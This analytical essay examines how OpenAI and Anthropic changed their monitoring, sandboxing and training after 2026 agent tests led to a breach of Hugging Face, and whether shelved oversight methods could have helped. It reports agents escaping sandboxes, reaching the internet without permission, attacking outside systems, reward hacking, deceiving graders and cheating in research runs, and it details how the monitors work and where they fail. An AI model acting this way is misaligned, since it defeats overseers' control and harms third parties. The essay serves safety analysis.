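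OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, 39 days after it had linked the breach to its agents. Anthropic paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. Carmakers had about two model years to make most of their airbags less forceful, but an oversight method had to be working in less than six weeks to help with OpenAI's restart.

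The time available in a crisis depends partly on how soon staff recognise that it has begun, and OpenAI could have had more. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

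### What each company adopted

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the chains of thought of most of its internal coding agents and many frontier training runs, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider system. Activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity as probes do, check every token the model writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

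OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes with fewer routes to the internet.

OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. Its incident report lists more safety material in pretraining and wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI was also building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions,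 including those from other agents.

The graders address a weakness that OpenAI found in the July tests. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

In late September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

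Anthropic built a classifier that detects, in real time, when a model in a test aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments, modified so that training would not encourage models to evade it. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. Its offline monitoring, which reviews agents' activity afterwards, now covers most internal uses of frontier agents.

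| Measure | Company | Origin | Does the model need retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of more training and tests | OpenAI | Already in-house | No |
| Activation classifiers on every token | OpenAI | In-house use against cyber misuse since GPT-5.6, now part of a new system | No |
| Stronger sandboxes and network isolation | Both | New work on existing systems | No |
| Real-time classifiers for escape attempts | Anthropic | New | No |
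| Wider offline monitoring | Anthropic | Already in-house | No |
| More safety material in pretraining | OpenAI | Already in-house | Yes, from pretraining |
| Wider use of reward models and of graders for how an agent worked | OpenAI | Already in-house | Yes |
| Training environments about untrusted instructions | OpenAI | New | Yes |
| Safety cases before training runs | OpenAI | Other safety-critical industries | No |

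The companies seldom explain where their ideas came from, so "new" means only that they describe building the measure after the incidents. Anthropic's engineers may well have drawn on published work for their classifiers. Safety cases came from outside the companies, and AI researchers had already published sketches of them, including one based on debate. But a safety case organises evidence about a system rather than supervising it.

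The grader that scores how an agent worked is closest to the shelved methods, because it resembles process supervision. OpenAI does not say whether this grader scores each step or only the attempt as a whole. OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under this advice, a grader could judge an agent's actions but not its written reasoning, so the reasoning would remain more useful to a monitor than if it were graded.

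### Existing safeguards in new places

Developers responded largely by using existing safeguards more widely. Released versions of OpenAI's models came with instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that could review risky actions, but the July tests used neither. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than 99%. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt it checked.

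OpenAI reports that its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Still, the agents often stated openly what they were doing, so a monitor reading their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence.

Anthropic had started some of its work before July for its own reasons. It had been building tools to catch cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, but by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than those tools could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of the environments for problems and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It also introduced protections against accidentally training on a model's chain of thought,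 after finding that this had happened in some runs.

The April work gave Anthropic a review process that it could tighten after the July incidents. OpenAI had already paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks when its evaluations missed some of the model's failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new evaluations and a monitor for whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. At both companies, staff could extend the tools they had built for smaller problems when larger ones came.

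### How training measures reached Astra

Astra is the best evidence that training measures also contributed. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models were given the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

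OpenAI designed the second test after studying the breach, and its alignment training focused on the same kind of behaviour. Astra's perfect score may therefore overstate how well it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. The results also don't show which change in training caused the improvement.

OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes in pretraining and more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Because pretraining is slow and OpenAI was already assessing Astra's cyber capabilities by 7 August, the pretraining changes had almost certainly begun before the breach. A pretraining change first proposed in late July would have had to wait for a later model, whereas OpenAI could start using a new monitor on Astra at once. New training environments take longer to adopt than monitors but less time than pretraining changes, because a developer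 can add them in the next round of reinforcement learning.

### Developments since September

The new containment failed its first serious test on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, when a research model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Either the new isolation had a gap or OpenAI had not fully applied it to that run. So measures that developers can adopt quickly may still need months of correction.

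OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors its own models in most internal and external uses. It has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. IT之家 also describes a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. These measures extend the summer's approach with more containment, monitoring and review.

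Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents, so the delay is poor evidence of how the company responds to a crisis.

### Whether the shelved methods were unready

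The companies' choices are evidence of unreadiness only if they would have adopted finished versions of the same methods. Even a fully tested version of debate might have gone unused in August, because a sandbox and a monitor are quicker ways to stop an agent from breaking into another company.

The need for containment largely explains what the companies did in the first few weeks, but both also traced part of the trouble to training. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The model before this training and several released Claude models did not misbehave to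 the same degree. Both companies therefore also had reason to look for better training methods, and they chose to repair environments and extend their existing reward models.

Debate was probably a poor match even for that part of the problem. Anyone who read the transcript could have recognised the copied program as cheating, so a judge would have needed little help. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. A critic trained through debate might have pointed out the cheating, but an ordinary monitor could do so for less money and without a new training method. Debate would be more useful if models cheated in ways a monitor could not recognise.

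Developers could also have adopted shelved work without disclosing it. OpenAI credits "new training techniques" for Astra's better refusals and refers to its "core alignment techniques" without describing either in detail, and one of them could come from published work that outsiders still count as shelved. Neither company mentions debate, but both describe their containment and monitoring much more fully than their training, so they would be more likely to leave out debate than, say, a new kind of sandbox.

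Most of the good reasons to think that debate and weak-to-strong supervision were unready come from the earlier experiments. Nobody had shown that debate training worked on long tasks with tools, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial had found no clear benefit. A team that took up either method in late July would have been starting a research project with less than six weeks to finish it.

OpenAI's later statements come closer to the problem these methods address. InfoCom reports that in December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a well-aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. Developers could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grew. The criteria for passing the first limit would centre on monitorability,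 because OpenAI finds more capable models harder to monitor.

A company that already trusted a method for supervising such systems would have less need for a limit, so OpenAI's proposal for one is better evidence of unreadiness than anything it did in the summer. But OpenAI also wants common standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind their competitors, which would be a reason to propose limits even if debate worked well.

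## Whether ideas outlast the systems they were tested on

Even if no shelved method could have been ready in the summer of 2026, the research behind it may still have been worth doing. A developer can discard an old implementation but keep the question, the test and the recipe, and AI systems may soon be able to build a new implementation from these in days. RLHF has already moved from video games to language models in this way. The argument holds up well for problems that people can measure, but it is much weaker for scalable oversight, because people can't easily tell whether a rebuilt method works on tasks they can't judge.

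### Using old research on new kinds of AI

Some alignment researchers argue that much of today's alignment work would still apply directly even if the most capable AI systems of the 2030s were not language models, as long as people could train those systems to do particular things. Such systems might learn mainly by updating a memory bank while in use, combine a neural network with a symbolic reasoning program, or learn to pursue goals before they know much about the world.

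Behavioural evaluations are the easiest to transfer to new systems. A test that catches a language model lying requires only a way to give the system a task and record its response, so researchers could run it on a different design without rebuilding the test.

Many experimental designs are almost as portable. In one, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and ask a second team to find it. In another, they reward a model for cheating on tasks and check whether it then misbehaves in other situations. A team could repeat either experiment on any system it can train, and an AI coding assistant could do most of the programming. The old results might not hold for the new system, but the team would already know what to test for.

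| Type of research | What the new system must provide | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | A way to set tasks and record responses | The test no longer predicts behaviour outside the test |
| Experiments on deliberately flawed models | Training that can produce a chosen flaw | The planted flaw differs from those that arise naturally |
| Training for honesty | Learning from examples or rewards | Honesty in training does not extend to new situations |
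| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning in readable text | There is no text to read |
| Sandboxes and access controls | A program running on a computer | The system finds a way around them |

People who make this argument concede that chain-of-thought research depends heavily on how language models work. Interpretability tools also depend on the system they are used on, although simple ones have mostly worked on new architectures after being refitted.

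They also concede that a new kind of AI might generalise differently from its training. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies language models prone to flattery might be useless for another system, even if that system can answer every question. A method that has lost its interface usually fails visibly, but this test would keep producing scores after they had become meaningless. Systems trained on data about the same world may develop similar internal concepts and habits, which would reduce the problem, but nobody can know in advance whether they will.

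### Using today's models to supervise their successors

Research on language models can also help with later AI systems without being applied to them directly. If it produces language models that people can trust, those models can help to train, test and monitor the later systems. For example, a company developing an unfamiliar kind of agent could have a trusted language model read the agent's actions, flag suspicious ones and search the agent's training data for problems.

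Google DeepMind expects to need something similar if AI ever far exceeds human abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it bootstrapping. People align one generation of AI systems, which then designs the next generation and aligns it better than people could. Only methods that align the model itself can provide this. Security measures may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best at research, and subtle sabotage of research is hard to detect. Most of the containment that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026 would therefore do little to enable bootstrapping.

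In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI even if none of the research agents try to sabotage the work. Much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and its errors are likely to be harder to find than those in human research.

Such a programme ends with an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming against its developers. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, this estimate can be badly wrong even if every piece of evidence is right, because the researchers may misjudge how the pieces are related. For example, suppose five tests each have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of missing a scheming model. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they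 share a single blind spot. An AI researcher could run every test correctly and still report the first figure by wrongly assuming that the tests are independent.

Better-behaved language models would also help developers build the successor sooner. If the successor were profitable, its developer might expand it before the safety work was finished, even with capable assistants doing that work.

### Whether a new paradigm will arrive first

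How much this matters depends on how soon AI development changes fundamentally. In 2025 Google DeepMind based its safety plans on the assumption that the current paradigm would continue for the foreseeable future. It defined that paradigm as using more computing power and data, relying on learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that use both more efficiently.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives several reasons for this assumption. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and similar growth seemed possible until 2030. Companies had also spent heavily on chips and staff suited to this approach, and no mature alternative looked as promising. The paper acknowledges that rising costs could push investors towards cheaper approaches.

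The consequences depend on how the assumption fails. If progress stalls, the safety plans become less relevant but also less necessary. If another paradigm takes over, many of the plans will "no longer be appropriate", and the company will have to rethink its approach.

DeepMind defines the paradigm broadly, so the assumption is less reassuring for oversight than it first appears. Looped transformers and latent reasoning both fit the definition, since developers still produce them by applying learning to large amounts of data and computing power. The paradigm could therefore continue as DeepMind expects, and chain-of-thought monitoring could still stop working. The change may also have no clear date, because developers can gradually replace a transformer's layers with new kinds, as they have already partly done in hybrid models.

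Researchers disagree about whether a new AI paradigm will arrive before AI systems take over most alignment research. Sceptics are nearly certain that one will arrive before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They compare today's research to studying the hand-written computer opponents in video games from around 2000, which would have revealed little about how language models work. They would not be reassured if the new paradigm came after AI systems had taken over, because they argue that people can't recognise when an AI's research merely looks good unless they understand which findings will carry over.

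Their opponents doubt that anyone needs a new paradigm to build AI that can do all the research people do. They also think developers could decide whether to trust such an AI by examining its overall judgment, without checking whether each of its alignment results will generalise. On this view, AI systems more capable than any human researcher would deal with a new paradigm, and they could use the old literature as they saw fit.

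The disagreement is about whether good judgment on questions people can check is evidence of good judgment on questions they can't. Weak-to-strong experiments rest on a similar assumption, which no experiment has tested on models beyond human ability. Until one does, it would be risky to shelve a method in the expectation that a trustworthy AI will adapt it later.

### How quickly AI agents can rebuild a method

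There is now evidence that AI agents can produce a working method for correcting measurable failures in days. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to correct safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules).

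*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published that August, was a broader test, covering ten failures that included deception, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of published methods, proposed one of their own, trained an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, and posted the score to a forum. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

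The researchers tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score it closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for instance, closes 75% of the gap. The measure is similar to performance gap recovered (PGR), which defines the gap differently. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give an overall score of 43%, and if a method fails to improve on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

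According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to write a proposal. On average, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast agents can search than of how good their ideas are.

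The agents' use of published work is the most relevant finding for shelved research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that 98% of the methods for sycophancy followed one published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. When they removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could be chance, but it suggests that old papers save later builders some work.

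A single extra idea was less useful. Agents that started from one of the human proposals did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that one more paper on a well-studied problem may add little. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because both groups had read the same literature.

The agents' methods and the human ones could also be very similar. For deception, the best agent method and the best human method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The human proposal was designed to be portable. The target model generates its own training data, so a later team could produce new data for a new model. But the proposal required a slower way of running this model, because faster software ignored one of the model family's features and spoiled the training. A later team would have to find details like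 this for its own model.

### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

The study also included a trial on a much stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on a standard index, tried to correct all ten failures in this version at once. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

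The automated system tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap, using only about 2,400 training examples drawn from simple templates and public datasets. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72%. This is much better evidence that automated alignment work can succeed on a production-grade model than the posterior-label trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no measurable benefit.

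The two percentages cover only the ten failures in the study, so they do not compare the models' overall alignment. The score came from Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Sonnet 5 also used Petri to guide its search, and 65% was the best of many attempts, so the figure is probably somewhat inflated. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to shape far more of the model's behaviour.

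The gains might also fade during extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a possibility the researchers did not test. The developer could apply the method again afterward, but would then need to check that it hadn't damaged what the model had learned from those tasks.

The smaller experiments show how easily such damage could go unnoticed. The best methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. They still passed the study's check on general abilities, which could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

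The evaluations needed adapting too. The researchers used a benchmark only if the model's starting score was between 0.05 and 0.9. A lower score might mean the model lacked a necessary ability, and a higher one left too little room for improvement. They ended up using five different models for the ten failures. A benchmark can therefore run unchanged on a new model and still be useless because the model already scores too high.

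Monitoring the agents is another weak point. A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of about 1,600 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. If later models reason less openly, people may be less able to trust AI agents to rebuild methods, even if the agents become better researchers.

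The study's largest limitation is its choice of problems. Chen and colleagues selected failures that have public benchmarks, and contrasted them with hard-to-supervise work such as scalable oversight. Their agents, like those in the weak-to-strong search, relied on a score for every attempt. An agent rebuilding debate for questions without an answer key would not have that score.

### A rough calculation of readiness

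The following calculation uses invented figures to show what the case for ideas depends on:

readiness = chance the interface persists × chance adaptation finishes in time

The first probability is a yearly probability raised to the power of the number of years on the shelf. The second probability assumes that the interface has persisted.

| Safeguard | Interface persists each year | Years on the shelf | Interface persists throughout | Adaptation finishes in time | Readiness |
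|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical device | 98% | 20 | 67% | 90% | 60% |
| Method tied to one training pipeline | 80% | 5 | 33% | 40% | 13% |
| Idea that is quick to rebuild | 95% | 5 | 77% | 80% | 62% |

The device does nearly as well as the idea even after four times as long on the shelf, because its surroundings hardly change. The pipeline-bound method does badly because its interface is less stable than the idea's and developers can't adapt it as reliably. Its readiness would rise from 13% to 31% if its interface were as stable as the idea's, or to 26% if developers could adapt it as reliably as the idea. Stability therefore matters slightly more than quick adaptation over five years.

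Slow adaptation reduces readiness once, while changes to the interface reduce it every year. With these figures, quick adaptation matters more for the first four years and stability matters more after that. After 20 years, the idea's readiness would be 29% and the pipeline-bound method's about 0.5%.

The idea's high score also depends on a generous description of its interface. Debate in general needs only models that can argue and a judge that can follow them. The version that worked for Google DeepMind also needed limits on critique length and a critic trained alongside the solver. Describing debate more abstractly makes its interface look more stable but leaves more work for the adaptation stage. If developers had only a 17% chance of finishing that work in time, the idea would be no readier than the pipeline-bound method.

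The formula also omits the chance that the adapted safeguard works. Suppose a redesigned airbag has a 95% chance of working, because carmakers can crash-test it, while a rebuilt oversight idea has a 30% chance of working on a model that people can't reliably judge. Including these chances lowers the airbag's score to 57% and the oversight idea's to 19%. For scalable oversight, this missing factor could matter more than either of the other two.

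### Retesting shelved methods

Researchers could keep shelved methods closer to readiness by regularly rerunning them on new models. When a major open model came out, a team would repeat the original experiment, record what had broken, try to repair it and publish how long the repair took. These records would gradually replace the invented figures above with measured ones. They would also show which methods to abandon, such as those where each repair took longer than the last.

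In the calculation, regular repairs have the same effect as a more stable interface. If changes have a 20% chance of breaking a pipeline-bound method each year, and a team can repair three out of four breaks, the yearly chance of losing the method falls to 5%, the same as for the idea that is quick to rebuild. A team that had practised the repairs would probably also adapt the method faster in an emergency. If this raised the team's chance of finishing in time from 40% to 80%, the method's readiness after five years would be 62%, compared with 13% without regular repairs.

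AI agents could make retesting affordable for small models. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training. The researchers have also released their code. Retesting would be slower and more expensive for failures that appear only when an agent works for days, since each experiment would take at least that long.

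Outside researchers could retest oversight methods on open models but would need a developer's help with closed ones. They would also have to replace the tests as models became too capable for them. For debate and weak-to-strong supervision, retesting would mostly have to use tasks with known answers. This retesting would save time in a crisis, but a developer would still have to decide how far to trust the method on other tasks.
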